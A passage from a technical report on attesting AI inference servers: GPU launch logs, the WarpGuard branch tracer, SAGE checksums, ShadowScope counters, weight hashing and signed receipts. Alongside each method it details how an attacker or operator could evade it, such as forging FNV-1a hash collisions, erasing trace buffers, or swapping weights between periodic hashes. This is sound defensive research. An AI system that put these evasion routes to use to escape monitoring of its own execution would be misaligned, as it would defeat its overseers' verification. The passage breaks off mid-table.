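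Bugs can also leave gaps in the log. CUPTI, NVIDIA's interface for writing such tools, left out some operations in CUDA graphs on recent GPUs until NVIDIA fixed the bug in version 12.8. NVIDIA has since fixed crashes and hangs that occurred while tracing graphs on Blackwell. A verifier who finds a gap can't tell whether a bug or an attacker caused it.

### The size of a launch log

A launch record could take 64 bytes: 32 for a hash of the GPU kernel, 24 for the launch settings, and 8 for a sequence number and the *call site*, the place in the CPU program that made the launch. The settings are the grid size (how many groups of threads run) and the block size (how many threads each group has), with three numbers for each. The example service would write

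$$600{,}000 \times 64\ \text{bytes} = 38.4\ \text{MB}$$

a second, or 3.3 TB a day. That is about a fortieth of the full branch trace of its Python processes, but it still comes to 3.3 MB per request.

This log, like the hashes of compiled code, can't distinguish a model from a retrained copy. Logging each GPU kernel's arguments, which include the addresses of the weights, wouldn't help much, since an address doesn't identify the data stored there.

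### Counting repeated graphs

The example service repeats the same launches at every step. If it submits them as a CUDA graph, the CPU makes one launch call per GPU per step, or 400 a second in total. A recorder in the CUDA library could use this repetition:

1. When the program builds a graph, write one record for each GPU kernel in it, then hash the list to get an identifier for the graph.
2. Each time the program runs the graph, write one record with the identifier and a sequence number.
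3. If the program changes the graph, compute a new identifier before the next run.

The third step is necessary because CUDA lets a program change operations in a finished graph, and a recorder that missed such a change would keep reporting the old identifier. The recorder would have to intercept every function that makes these changes. NVIDIA's operations guide for confidential GPUs (2025) lists several of them.

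With 16 batch sizes and 8 GPUs, the service has 128 graphs. Their full contents total 12 MB, which the server sends once. After that, the amount of data it sends depends on how much detail the verifier wants.

| What the log records | Records per second | Volume per day |
|---|---|---|
| Every GPU kernel launch | 600,000 | 3.3 TB |
| Every graph run, with one graph per layer | 32,000 | 177 GB |
| Every graph run, with one graph per step | 400 | 2.2 GB |
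| A count of runs for each graph, once a minute | about 2 | 12 MB |

The counts don't preserve the order of the steps, but a verifier can compare them with the number of tokens billed. Each GPU performs 4.32 million steps a day. If every step used the graph for 128 requests, the server could have produced at most 553 million tokens, which is consistent with the 500 million it sold. If the operator had billed customers for a billion tokens, at least 447 million of them would have had to come from somewhere else.

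A graph identifier also depends on the order and settings of every launch in a step, so an attacker who replaced one approved GPU kernel with another or changed the number of threads would change the identifier.

Three features make some graphs harder to summarize. A graph can contain a condition that the GPU evaluates while running, and the identifier doesn't show which branch the GPU took. The GPU can also launch a graph itself, and according to NVIDIA's *Known Issues*, Nsight Compute can profile such a graph only as a whole. Graphs can also call functions on the CPU, which CUPTI could not trace until CUDA 13.1, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*. A designer can avoid these problems by approving only graphs without these features.

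Operators of confidential servers already have a reason to use CUDA graphs, because confidential mode adds a delay to each launch. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* lists wider use of CUDA graphs among its remedies for this delay.

Even a complete launch log can't show whether an attacker hijacked a GPU kernel after it started.

### One record per warp

WarpGuard, the prototype by Lindenmeier and colleagues, also records the path each GPU kernel takes. It adds recording code to programs as they run and doesn't need their source code, so it works with closed software such as TensorRT. It uses DynamoRIO to rewrite the CPU program and NVBit to rewrite each GPU kernel before its first launch.

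WarpGuard records execution by *basic block*, a run of instructions with no jumps into or out of its middle. Logging every block for every thread would produce far too much data. Because the 32 threads of a warp normally execute the same instruction together, only the lowest-numbered active thread writes a 16-byte record when the warp enters a block.

| Field | Bits | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|
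| Function | 32 | The function within the GPU kernel |
| Block | 32 | The block's position in that function |
| Multiprocessor | 16 | The part of the GPU that ran the warp |
| Warp | 16 | The warp's number on that multiprocessor |
| Active mask | 32 | Which of the 32 threads were running |

Threads in a warp sometimes *diverge*, meaning they take different sides of a branch. Suppose a GPU kernel runs block A for positive numbers and block B for others, then continues with block C. In one warp, threads 0 to 19 have positive numbers and threads 20 to 31 don't. The GPU runs A for the first 20 threads while the others wait, then B for the other 12, then C for all 32. Thread 0 records A, thread 20 records B, and thread 0 records C.

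In a single sequence, the step from A to B would look like a forbidden jump. The verifier avoids this false alarm by tracking each active mask separately. When all 32 threads resume together, it doesn't check the jump to C, because the point where the groups rejoin may not directly follow the last block of each group. It also doesn't check how a newly separated group reached its starting point.

Every divergence therefore leaves a few jumps unchecked, although WarpGuard still confirms that each block belongs to the GPU kernel. An attacker who could make the threads of a warp diverge at the right moment might be able to exploit those unchecked jumps.

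### The launch record and the three checks

WarpGuard connects the GPU's path to the CPU program in five steps:

1. Just before the CPU program launches a GPU kernel, the code added by DynamoRIO notes the call site and the CPU thread.
2. WarpGuard intercepts the launch and reads this note.
3. It hashes the GPU kernel and every function the kernel can call. It saves the hash for later launches.
4. It sends the verifier a record containing the launch number, hash, grid size, block size, CPU thread and call site.
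5. It labels the GPU's branch records with the same launch number.

The verifier holds a map of permitted jumps for the CPU program, another for each GPU kernel, and a rule for each call site. It makes three checks:

- *CPU trace:* every jump by the CPU program must be on its map.
- *Launches:* the rule for the call site must allow this GPU kernel with these settings. An unknown hash indicates altered code, and a known hash at the wrong call site indicates a substitution.
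- *GPU trace:* every block must belong to the GPU kernel named in the launch record, and a permitted jump must connect consecutive blocks from the same warp, except where threads diverge or rejoin.

The prototype automatically checks only the GPU trace. It collects the CPU trace without checking it, and it prints the launch records for a person to compare with the rules. A person could make that comparison for a robot that runs a few models, but not for 600,000 launches a second.

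Call sites would also be less informative in a PyTorch server than in a program written for one robot. PyTorch launches the GPU kernels for matrix multiplication from the same few places in its code for every layer and model, so the rule for each call site would have to allow many kernels. A graph identifier is probably a better basis for a rule here.

### Results on a Jetson

Lindenmeier and colleagues tested WarpGuard on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices, whose CPU and GPU share 8 GB of memory. They measured one mode that records every basic block and another that records only the first block of each function.

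| Slowdown | Every block | First block of each function |
|---|---|---|
| SPECaccel, average | 39.3 times | 26.7 times |
| SPECaccel, range | 2.4 to 128 times | 1.2 to 113 times |
| Eight TensorRT models, range | 15.5 to 120 times | 1.9 to 6.9 times |

SPECaccel is a set of test programs for server GPUs. The researchers used its smallest workload size, but three programs still didn't fit in the Jetson's memory.

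The SPECaccel averages overstate the overhead for a long-running service because they include the time NVBit takes to rewrite each GPU kernel, which happens only once. The program that slowed down 128-fold normally finishes in 0.56 seconds, and NVBit spent 63.7 seconds rewriting its kernels. Another program normally runs for 17.8 seconds and launches one kernel 1,000 times. Rewriting took only 0.7 seconds, and the program ran for 2.4 times as long as normal.

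Most of the remaining overhead comes from the instrumentation tools, DynamoRIO and NVBit. When WarpGuard inserted code that recorded nothing, the programs ran almost as slowly as with full recording. In simple tests, each tool on its own slowed programs by up to about five times.

The TensorRT models are closer to the workloads this report covers. With every block recorded, the image classifier ResNet-50 still processed 20.5 images a second, but the object detector YOLOv3-Tiny processed only 0.22. YOLOv3-Tiny produced 1.2 million records per launch and an image-sharpening model produced 3.2 million, too many for either the CPU thread collecting them or the verifier to keep up. The other six models produced between 1,700 and 42,000.

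Lindenmeier and colleagues call the overheads moderate, which is fair for the faster mode, where ResNet-50 processed 82.1 images a second. But an obstacle detector that responds every 4.5 seconds would be too slow for a moving robot.

The faster mode also provides weaker evidence. It doesn't record an attacker's jump into the middle of a function. Compilers usually merge small functions into the code that calls them, which leaves many GPU kernels with only one function. For those kernels, the log records that each warp started but not the path it took.

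### Catching a hijacked GPU kernel

The researchers also reproduced an attack by Guo and colleagues. A GPU kernel calls a function, `sum1`, that adds 1 to a value in memory. The attacker supplies an out-of-range index, which makes `sum1` overwrite its own return address. It then jumps to `sum2`, which adds 10, instead of returning to the kernel.

WarpGuard raised no alarm in a normal run. In the attack, `sum2` passed the first part of the GPU check because it belongs to the same GPU kernel, but failed the second because the map contains no jump from the end of `sum1` to `sum2`. This is good evidence that the method can work, but it comes from a single planted bug. Lindenmeier and colleagues argue that WarpGuard would detect the attacks on launches and GPU code (classes C to E), but they report no experiments on them.

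The verifier would miss some hijacks. The map lets a function return to any place that calls it, so an attacker could make `sum1` return to the wrong caller without triggering an alarm. The verifier also accepts any destination for certain jumps whose targets it can't determine in advance.

### Scaling the trace to the example service

If the example service produced between 1,700 and 42,000 records per launch, its trace would look like this:

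| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Records per second | 1.0 billion | 25 billion |
| Volume per second | 16 GB | 403 GB |
| Volume per day | 1.4 PB | 35 PB |
| Volume per request | 1.4 GB | 35 GB |

These rates assume that the service keeps its normal speed, but it would slow down. With a 15.5-fold slowdown, the operator would need 124 GPUs to do the work of 8. Even a 1.9-fold slowdown would lengthen a 20-millisecond step to 38 milliseconds.

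The number of records per launch comes from image models on the Orin Nano, which has 8 multiprocessors. An H100 has 132 and can run many more warps at once. If a launch used 132 groups of 8 warps and each warp entered 20 basic blocks, it would produce about 21,000 records, which is within the range in the table. But a loop that each warp repeated 100 times would add at least 105,600 more.

Another advantage of the Jetson is that its CPU and GPU share memory, so WarpGuard can write its trace where the CPU can read it directly. On a server, the trace has to cross the link between the CPU and GPU. The high estimate for the trace is 50 GB a second per GPU. An H100's link carries at most about 64 GB a second in each direction, and the service also needs that link for its own data.

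Sampling would reduce the volume. If WarpGuard recorded a random fraction $p$ of launches, the chance of recording at least one of $n$ hijacked launches would be

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

Recording one launch in 10,000 would reduce the trace to between 1.6 and 40 MB a second. If an attacker hijacked one kernel at every step on one GPU, or 50 launches a second, the trace would have a 99% chance of including at least one hijacked launch within about 15 minutes. If the attacker needed only one hijacked launch, it would almost certainly go unrecorded. These odds also require that the attacker cannot predict which launches will be recorded.

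### Weak points in the design

A dishonest operator could fake WarpGuard's evidence, as explained earlier. In the prototype, an outside attacker who hijacks the monitored CPU program could also tamper with WarpGuard's recorder, because the two run in the same process. WarpGuard is supposed to detect such hijacking. Lindenmeier and colleagues suggest moving the recorder to a separate process to make it faster, which would also improve security.

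NVBit keeps its trace buffer in memory that the traced GPU kernel can also write to, so a hijacked kernel could erase the evidence before the CPU reads it. Lindenmeier and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that an attacker would first have to find the buffer, whose address can vary. But NVBit writes that address into the code it adds, so an attacker who can read the code might find it. Sending the trace in smaller batches gives the attacker less time but requires more transfers.

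WarpGuard can't check JIT-compiled code, because its maps have to exist before the program runs. Compiling all GPU kernels in advance, as the previous section recommends, would avoid most of this problem.

The hash is easier to fix but currently very weak. WarpGuard uses FNV-1a, a 64-bit hash designed for speed. For each byte $b$, it updates the hash $h$ by computing

$$h \leftarrow ((h \oplus b) \times q) \bmod 2^{64},$$

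where $\oplus$ combines bits and $q$ is a fixed odd number. Anyone can reverse this step. An attacker can therefore work forward from altered code and backward from the approved hash until the two meet. This takes roughly four billion steps in each direction, which one computer can do quickly. The attacker would have to put the matching bytes in instructions that never run.

For many changes, the attacker wouldn't even need to do this. The hash covers each instruction's position and *opcode* (the operation, such as "add") but not its operands, such as the number to add. Changing the 1 in `sum1` to 10 would probably leave the hash unchanged. WarpGuard contradicts this definition in its security analysis, where it claims that the hash covers all instruction bytes. The loader fills in some operands when it places code in memory, which might be why the hash leaves operands out. A designer could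 blank out only those operands and apply SHA-256 to everything else. Since WarpGuard hashes each GPU kernel only once, the stronger hash would add little overhead.

### Profiling in confidential mode

A confidential server limits what any recorder can measure. GPUs have performance counters that measure how the hardware runs a program, but full confidential mode disables them because an attacker could use them to infer what the GPU is doing (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*). According to ACM Queue, the H100 enforces this in hardware.

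NVIDIA's profilers are unavailable too. NVIDIA lists as a known issue that Nsight Compute doesn't support profiling in any confidential mode, and explains in its operations guide that firewalls block Nsight Systems, a related tool. In its August 2025 release notes, NVIDIA (2025) also rules out developer tools in Protected PCIe, the mode that connects eight Hopper GPUs to one CVM. The example service would need this mode if it ran on Hopper GPUs.

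CC-DevTools, a separate mode for developers, keeps the encryption but turns the counters back on. Nertney and Mandakolathur present it as the way to profile confidential applications, but the known-issues list appears to exclude it for Nsight Compute. This disagreement hardly matters for attestation because, according to the release notes, a GPU started in this mode fails attestation. A verifier therefore could not have both the counters and a valid GPU report.

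Recording launches in software probably works, at least in some configurations. In CUPTI 12.9, NVIDIA added a record of the pauses that occur when a confidential GPU changes its encryption keys, which would have little purpose if CUPTI could not run in confidential mode. Also, a recorder that only intercepts library calls doesn't need the hardware counters.

NVIDIA's confidential-mode documents don't mention NVBit, so it is unclear whether it works in that mode. It might, because it rewrites code and doesn't need the counters. But WarpGuard's way of sharing memory between the GPU and CPU would not transfer directly, because the GPU can't write to the CVM's private memory in confidential mode. Unless the server has newer hardware that encrypts the link between the GPU and CPU, the trace has to pass through a *bounce buffer*, a shared area that holds only encrypted data.

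A large trace would also use up the encryption keys faster. Protected PCIe can't replace its keys while running, and according to the release notes, transfers fail once the unique values for encrypting messages run out. The operator has to restart the CVM to get new keys.

According to the operations guide, CUDA's usual method for timing GPU work is inaccurate in confidential mode. FlashInfer, a library of GPU kernels for language models, reads the GPU's global timer instead, and a launch recorder could get its timestamps the same way.

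### The hardware that would help

Lindenmeier and colleagues cite work reporting that CPUs can record their own branches with under 5% overhead. They know of no public equivalent for NVIDIA GPUs and propose two designs for one.

A GPU could be built to write its branch trace directly to protected memory on the CPU side. A hijacked GPU kernel then couldn't erase the trace, and the GPU wouldn't need NVBit's added code. The volume would still be a problem, because the service would produce 16 to 403 GB of trace data a second if the hardware recorded the same events.

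The other is a circuit that hashes the path inside the GPU and reports only the hash. With one 32-byte hash per launch, the example service would produce 19 MB a second. The researchers found that computing such hashes in software slowed the GPU too much for a system that has to respond in real time. The verifier also can't tell from a single hash where a path went wrong, and has to know every acceptable value in advance.

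Predicting these values is infeasible for programs whose execution path depends heavily on their input, but it might be practical for much of a language model. The path of a matrix multiplication rarely depends on the numbers being multiplied, so each combination of GPU kernel and launch settings might have only a few valid hashes. The hardware would have to hash each warp separately and combine the results in a fixed order, because the order in which warps run can vary between launches. GPU kernels that process conversations of varying length would have more valid paths, so the operator would need to pad their inputs or list more hashes.

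Lindenmeier and colleagues also ask for GPU memory that can't be both writable and executable. This would stop attackers from injecting new code.

NVIDIA's GPUs already have some event-recording hardware. NVIDIA's support page *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM* mentions a "Hardware Event System" that gives developers low-level access to the GPU. This system could replace the launch recorder in the CUDA library if it could report launches in full confidential mode to memory the application can't change.

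## Checking the GPU without tracing it

A full trace of the example service's GPU branches would produce petabytes of data a day, so a designer may want to check the GPU another way. Researchers have tried timing a calculation on the GPU, comparing performance counters with those of a trusted run, measuring delays inside the chip, and hashing the weights in GPU memory. These methods produce far less data than a trace, but the verifier must take more on trust.

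### A checksum with a deadline

Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2023), in *SAGE*, describe a way to establish trust in a GPU that holds no secret key. A verifier program runs on the same machine, in an enclave protected by Intel's SGX. It sends the GPU a small program that computes a checksum of its own code, and it times the answer:

1. The verifier sends each of the GPU's multiprocessors an unpredictable number, so an attacker can't compute the checksum in advance.
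2. Each thread repeatedly reads part of the checksum program from memory and mixes it into a running total. The total determines which part the thread reads next.
3. A read takes 250 to 500 clock cycles. While a thread waits, it does additions and shifts that also affect the total.
4. The GPU adds up the threads' totals and returns the result.
5. The verifier repeats the calculation on the CPU. It accepts the GPU only if the result is correct and arrived on time.

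The verifier and the checksum program then agree on a secret key, and the program runs only GPU kernels authenticated with that key.

Suppose an attacker changes one instruction of the checksum program but keeps a copy of the original. Whenever a thread reads the changed location, the attacker has to supply the original value. The attacker can't predict which reads will hit that location, so every read has to be checked, which takes time. The GPU has little spare capacity to hide this work because the checksum occupies every multiprocessor and leaves few registers free. Extra values would have to go into shared memory, where an access takes about 30 cycles instead of 4.

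The method fails if anyone finds a faster way to compute the same checksum, because an attacker could use the time saved to tamper. The researchers therefore wrote the main loop directly in machine code, after working out much of the instruction format themselves. Their version was about 230% faster than the one NVIDIA's assembler produced.

On an NVIDIA A100, the checksum took 0.4941 seconds on average. The researchers set the deadline at 0.4964 seconds, which the unmodified checksum would miss about 0.5% of the time. They then added one no-op instruction to the 428 in the loop. The average rose to 0.4977 seconds, and even the fastest run, at 0.4966 seconds, missed the deadline, though by only 0.2 milliseconds.

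The version that passed this test does not stop an attacker from running an altered program that computes the checksum over an intact copy stored elsewhere. SAGE can prevent this by rewriting one of its own instructions as it runs, but the GPU keeps using the old instruction until the loop pushes it out of the instruction cache, which requires a much longer loop.

| Checksum program | Time on the GPU | Share of peak GPU speed | Time to check on an Intel CPU |
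|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 0.49 seconds | 99% | 102 seconds |
| Self-modifying code | 0.13 seconds | 75% | 47 seconds |
| Self-modifying code with an added inner loop | 12.4 seconds | 100% | 39 minutes |

Running at 75% of peak speed leaves idle capacity that an attacker could use. The inner loop uses that capacity, but the researchers consider the checking time impractical. So no tested version combines protection against copying, full use of the GPU and a practical checking time.

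### SAGE on a current server

SAGE's adversary is a remote attacker who controls the host's software. The verifier must trust the CPU, the GPU and their firmware, and know the GPU's exact model and clock speed. A dishonest operator could install a faster GPU than it declared and use the time saved to cheat.

The operator could also forward the challenge to a faster GPU elsewhere. Ivanov and colleagues argue that network delay would reveal this, but a GPU that was 10% faster would finish about 49 milliseconds early, and a message can cross a data center in well under a millisecond. To detect the forwarding by its delay, the verifier would need a much shorter checksum, which would make small changes harder to detect.

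Extra GPUs of the same model would probably help an attacker, although Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues (2022) argue in a preprint of the SAGE paper that they give no advantage. The threads work independently until the GPU adds their totals, so two GPUs could split the work and finish in about half the time. The verifier would have to test all 8 of the example service's GPUs at once, so that none was free to help another.

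The preprint also lists the GPU driver and the CUDA runtime as trusted. The published version drops them from the list, but its design still relies on CUDA to keep other programs from accessing the memory that holds decrypted code and data. An attacker who controls the operating system could replace the driver, so this protection seems weaker than the paper claims.

Even with these problems solved, SAGE would suit the example service poorly. Ivanov and colleagues say that the verifier has to establish trust again before the user runs another GPU kernel. Repeating a half-second checksum before each of 1,500 launches would stretch a 20-millisecond step to about 12 minutes. To avoid this, the service would have to run as one long kernel. SAGE's launch overhead fell below 5% only for kernels that ran longer than 14.24 milliseconds, about a thousand times the service's average.

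SAGE also can't detect an attack that exploits a bug in the approved GPU kernel after it starts.

It is more realistic to use this method as a second check alongside the GPU's hardware attestation. Ivanov and colleagues point out that an attacker would then have to defeat both. The checks aren't fully independent for a remote customer, who still relies on SGX's keys to confirm that the verifier is genuine.

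### Comparing performance counters with a trusted run

A GPU's performance counters include the number of instructions executed and the amount of memory read. *ShadowScope* (Almusaddar, Williams and colleagues, 2025) records these counts during trusted runs and compares them with the counts from later runs. Its record is much smaller than WarpGuard's because it contains a few totals per sample and no branches.

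The comparison requires the start and end of each GPU kernel, so ShadowScope launches a tiny marker kernel before and after each one. The marker performs an atomic compare-and-swap, an operation that ordinary GPU programs rarely use, so it appears as a spike in one of the counters. Markers can also encode the launch settings, which the verifier uses to choose the reference. A segment matches if its correlation with the reference exceeds 0.8, and four mismatches in a row raise an alarm.

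The researchers collected 100 normal traces and 100 attack traces for each test program.

| Attack | GPU | Average detection rate | Average false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow that redirects a GPU kernel | Tesla V100 | 96% | 9% |
| Skipping a layer of an image classifier | Tesla V100 | 95% | 2% |
| Rowhammer | RTX 4060 | 100% | 4% |
| Slowing other programs by blocking memory | RTX 4060 | 100% | 4% |

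Short GPU kernels gave the worst results. For a sorting program, the detection rate was 87% and the false-alarm rate 25%. Almusaddar and colleagues explain that some fast kernels finish before the counters supply 20 readings. The example service's GPU kernels last about 13 microseconds on average, so they would probably be hard to check individually.

Even the lowest average false-alarm rate would be too high for a busy service. If the verifier checked each decoding step on each GPU as one trace, a 2% rate would produce 8 false alarms a second.

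Other workloads on the GPU also disturb the counters. When the researchers ran the image classifier AlexNet alone, the counters' average similarity to the baseline was 0.982, where 1 is a perfect match. Similarity fell to 0.953 when more copies of AlexNet ran alongside it, and to 0.897 when a simple vector addition program did. The researchers expect this could cause more false alarms, but they measured only similarity under these conditions, not detection. A server that runs one workload per GPU would avoid most of the problem.

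ShadowScope assumes that the attacker has no special privileges and can't alter the counters or the readings. An operator could submit readings from an earlier run. The method also doesn't work in full confidential mode, which disables the counters.

Like a branch trace, ShadowScope would normally miss a change to the weights. It detected Rowhammer from the attacker's repeated memory accesses, not from the flipped bits. If the attacker stopped before monitoring began, the damaged model would probably produce normal counts.

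Almusaddar and colleagues also designed a hardware version, ShadowScope+. Each multiprocessor would send its counts to an on-GPU checking circuit, which could stop a suspicious GPU kernel without help from the CPU. No software would have to read the counters, so a future GPU might be able to use this design in confidential mode.

So far ShadowScope+ exists only in simulation, on a model of the GTX 480, a GPU from 2010. It slowed programs by 0.4% to 9.2%, averaging 4.6%, and added about 0.03% to the chip's area. It detected a missing layer in both image classifiers tested. For buffer overflows, the researchers report low similarity between normal and attacked runs, but no detection or false-alarm rates.

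### Timing fingerprints of rented GPUs

A customer may also doubt that the provider is supplying the GPU it advertised. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a test that a customer can run without administrator access or a key from NVIDIA.

The test relies on distances inside the chip, which cause a multiprocessor to receive data from some parts of memory slightly sooner than from others. The customer's program has one multiprocessor at a time read a chain of addresses, in which each read must wait for the previous one. This produces a table of delays for each multiprocessor and memory region.

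This pattern is very stable. During six hours at full load on an RTX 5090, a multiprocessor's delay typically varied by 0.09 clock cycles, or 0.025% of the average. A simple classifier distinguished that GPU from an RTX PRO 6000 with 100% accuracy, even after the researchers removed differences in average delay. But the two products have different numbers of multiprocessors (170 and 188), so a much simpler test could tell them apart. A provider that moves a customer to another GPU would more likely choose one of the same model. Alpay and Alpay didn't test that case and cite earlier research for it.

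The evidence about the GPU's class is better. On an H200, the multiprocessors fell into two groups of 66, and reading from the other group's side of memory took 31 cycles longer. On a B200, which contains two chips in one package, the groups had 74 multiprocessors each and the delay was 30 cycles. The older V100 showed no split. A provider would therefore struggle to pass off a V100 as a B200 if the customer could trust the timings.

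These differences also affect SAGE, whose checksum reads from unpredictable addresses. SAGE already hides much longer memory delays behind other work, so 30 cycles might not matter. But a designer would still have to measure new deadlines for each type of GPU.

The researchers also used network delays to check location. If a message takes time $t$ to reach the server and return, the server can be no farther away than

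$$r = \frac{1}{2}\,t \times \frac{2}{3}c,$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $\frac{2}{3}c$ is roughly the speed of a signal in optical fiber. The provider can delay a reply to appear farther away, but can't make it arrive sooner. Measurements from 168 places put the B200 within 44 km of its claimed data center and ruled out all 11 false locations tested.

This evidence goes into a certificate containing hashes of the measurements, the test program and its settings. The hashes show that nobody changed the measurements later, but not that a GPU produced them. The certificate formula includes no nonce or hardware signature, so a dishonest provider could resubmit an earlier set of measurements. A customer who runs the test and sends the results out directly has better evidence, although the provider still controls the driver and the host.

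Even a perfect fingerprint would identify only the device. Once the test ends, the provider can run any model on the genuine GPU.

### Hashing the weights in GPU memory

The model itself needs a different kind of check. A server can hash its weights after loading them and repeat the hash while it runs. An ordinary hash processes data in sequence, which is slow on a GPU. A *Merkle tree* divides the data into chunks that the GPU can hash in parallel, then combines the hashes in pairs. For four chunks with hashes $h_1$ to $h_4$, the final hash, or *root*, is

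$$H\big(H(h_1 \,\|\, h_2)\,\|\,H(h_3 \,\|\, h_4)\big).$$

Changing any weight changes the root. If a developer updates one chunk, the server needs to recompute only that chunk's hash and the hashes above it.

*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes a system that hashes models and data sets on the GPU with Merkle trees or *lattice hashing*, which adds up the hashes of the parts. The system handles weights scattered across GPU memory and data that travels from storage to the GPU without passing through the CPU. It made the time-critical phases of authentication up to 269 times faster for models and up to 180 times faster for data sets.

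Spoczynski and Melara (2025) of Intel Labs propose a similar framework in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*. They wrote GPU versions of standard hash functions and connected them to a tool that can recheck a running model every 30 seconds. The GPU must be inside the CVM's trust boundary. They list hardware attestation of the hash as a future feature that depends on TDX Connect, Intel's technology for extending a CVM's protection to devices such as GPUs.

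The PyTorch example currently reads the model file to hash it, then opens the file again to load the model. An attacker could replace the file between the two reads, so that the model uses weights that were never hashed. The program should instead load the weights once and hash the copy in GPU memory.

The reference hash also has to match that copy. A server may convert weights to a different precision or split them across GPUs, so the developer's hash of the original file may not match even when the model is genuine.

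### The cost of hashing 70 GB

The example service's model takes up 70 GB if each weight uses one byte. Spoczynski and Melara claim a delay of under a millisecond per gigabyte, which would mean less than 0.07 seconds for the whole model. Elsewhere they say checking 100 GB takes "seconds", which suggests a much slower rate.

The time needed to read the weights sets a lower limit. At the peak read rates that Alpay and Alpay measured, reading 70 GB takes 10 milliseconds on a B200, 43 on an RTX PRO 6000 and 79 on a V100. With the weights split across 8 B200s, it takes 1.25 milliseconds.

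Computing the hash will probably take longer than reading the data. SHA-256 needs roughly 2,000 integer operations for each 64-byte block. An A100 has 6,912 integer units and runs at about 1.4 GHz, so it could hash at most about 310 GB a second. Eight A100s would need about 28 milliseconds for the model, which is longer than one decoding step.

| How often the service hashes its weights | GPU time on 8 B200s, counting only reads | GPU time on 8 A100s, estimated for SHA-256 |
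|---|---|---|
| Every 30 seconds | 0.004% | 0.09% |
| Once per request | 1.4% | 32% |
| Every decoding step | 6% | 140%, so impossible |

Hashing every 30 seconds is therefore cheap, even if the estimate for SHA-256 is wrong by a factor of ten.

### What can change between two hashes

In 30 seconds, the example service performs 1,500 steps and produces about 174,000 tokens. An attacker with a second set of weights in GPU memory could use that time as follows:

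1. The server hashes the approved weights and gets the correct root.
2. The attacker changes a pointer so that the service uses the other weights.
3. The service answers about 350 requests with the wrong model.
4. The attacker restores the pointer before the next hash, which is also correct.

Hashing at random times would make this riskier for an attacker, but one who controls the pointer doesn't need to restore it. The server can keep hashing the approved weights while it answers with different ones. The evidence has to show that the model read its weights from the addresses the server hashed.

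Periodic hashing works much better against damage that persists. If a Rowhammer attack flips a bit in the weights, the next hash will differ, and the operator will learn of the attack after 15 seconds on average. Hashing can therefore detect the GPUHammer attack, which an allowlist of GPU kernels or an analysis like Honeycomb's would miss.

A remote verifier also needs to know that the GPU computed the hash, because a compromised server could save the correct root and return it every time. To prevent this, a nonce has to go into the hash of every chunk, which forces the server to process all the weights again. If the nonce were added only to the root, the server could combine it with the saved value. To compute the expected answer, the verifier needs its own copy of the weights. A trusted program in the CVM could do this check for a customer who isn't allowed to see the weights. A server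 that kept an unused copy of the approved weights could still pass.

A correct hash can supply the model's identity for a receipt, but the receipt still needs evidence that connects those weights to the response.

The table below assumes that each method's trust requirements hold. For SAGE and ShadowScope, this excludes an operator who controls the hardware.

| Claim | SAGE | ShadowScope | Timing fingerprint | Hash of weights in GPU memory |
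|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The server loaded approved code | For GPU code only | No | No | No |
| 2. The server launched approved GPU kernels | For those that SAGE starts | Weak evidence | No | No |
| 3. The GPU kernels followed permitted paths | No | Weak evidence | No | No |
| 4. This output came from this model and input | Only if the whole model runs inside SAGE's protected environment | No | No | Shows which weights were in memory, but not whether the model used them |
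| 5. The weights came from this data and training procedure | No | No | No | No |

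## Attesting the inputs and outputs of a served model

A customer wants to know whether a particular model produced a particular answer (claim 4), but a hash of the weights in GPU memory only identifies a model that the server had available. A *receipt* is a signed record that binds one request, one response and the identity of the model and software that supposedly produced the response. Attested software hashes the input and output, and the verifier relies on launch-time attestation for everything in between, so the server doesn't have to log branches or GPU kernel launches.

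### What to put in a receipt

| Field | Contents | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | A random number from the customer | The operator reuses an old receipt |
| Request hash | Hash of the exact bytes the customer sent | The operator answers a different question |
| Prompt hash | Hash of everything the model read | The operator adds hidden instructions |
| Model hashes | Hashes of the weights, adapters and tokenizer | The operator uses a cheaper model |
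| Software measurement | The CVM's launch measurement and the GPU's evidence | Modified software signs false receipts |
| Sampling settings and seed | The settings that control random choices, and the random number generator's starting value | Nobody can repeat the calculation |
| Output hash | Hash of the exact response | The operator edits the answer |
| Time | When the server finished | An auditor can't match the answer to a model version |
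| Sequence number | The receipt's place in the server's list | The operator hides some receipts |

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behavior, and a tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens.

The request and the prompt need separate hashes because a chat server rewrites each request before the model reads it. The server adds earlier messages, markers that show who wrote what, and a *system prompt* (the operator's standing instructions). Customers can check the request hash, but they can check the prompt hash only if they know everything the server added. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a design for prompts that are partly secret. Software in the protected environment joins the system prompt, the scoring rules and the application, then hashes the result before the model reads it. An auditor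 who has the secret parts can later confirm that the model used them.

The seed matters because language models usually choose each token partly at random. An operator who controls the seed can try many and keep the answer it likes best. The attested software can prevent this by computing

$$\text{seed} = H(\text{nonce} \,\|\, \text{request hash}),$$

which leaves the operator nothing to choose.

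A CVM usually gets the date from its host or the network, so a dishonest operator could falsify it. The grant-evaluation design therefore gets a timestamp from an outside authority. If the authority stamps the finished receipt, the receipt must have existed by the stamped time, and the nonce shows that the server made it after the customer sent the request.

### Fitting a receipt into 64 bytes

Intel's TDX report has only 64 free bytes, enough for two SHA-256 hashes. The server therefore hashes the whole receipt and fills the field with

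$$\text{SHA-256}(\text{receipt}) \,\|\, \text{nonce}.$$

Each half is 32 bytes long. The customer gets the full receipt along with the signed report, hashes the receipt and compares the result with the hash in the report. The receipt's format must mark where each field begins and ends, or two receipts with different meanings could consist of the same bytes.

The server could request a new hardware quote for every response, or it could create a signing key at startup, get one quote with the public key's hash in its 64-byte field, and then sign each receipt in software. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) measured both methods with Intel's SGX. A hardware quote took 23 to 32 milliseconds, and a software signature took 0.18 to 4.84 milliseconds. Fresh GPU evidence takes longer. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) took about 0.75 seconds to get evidence from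 both an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA GPU.

| Signing method | Work per day for the example service |
|---|---|
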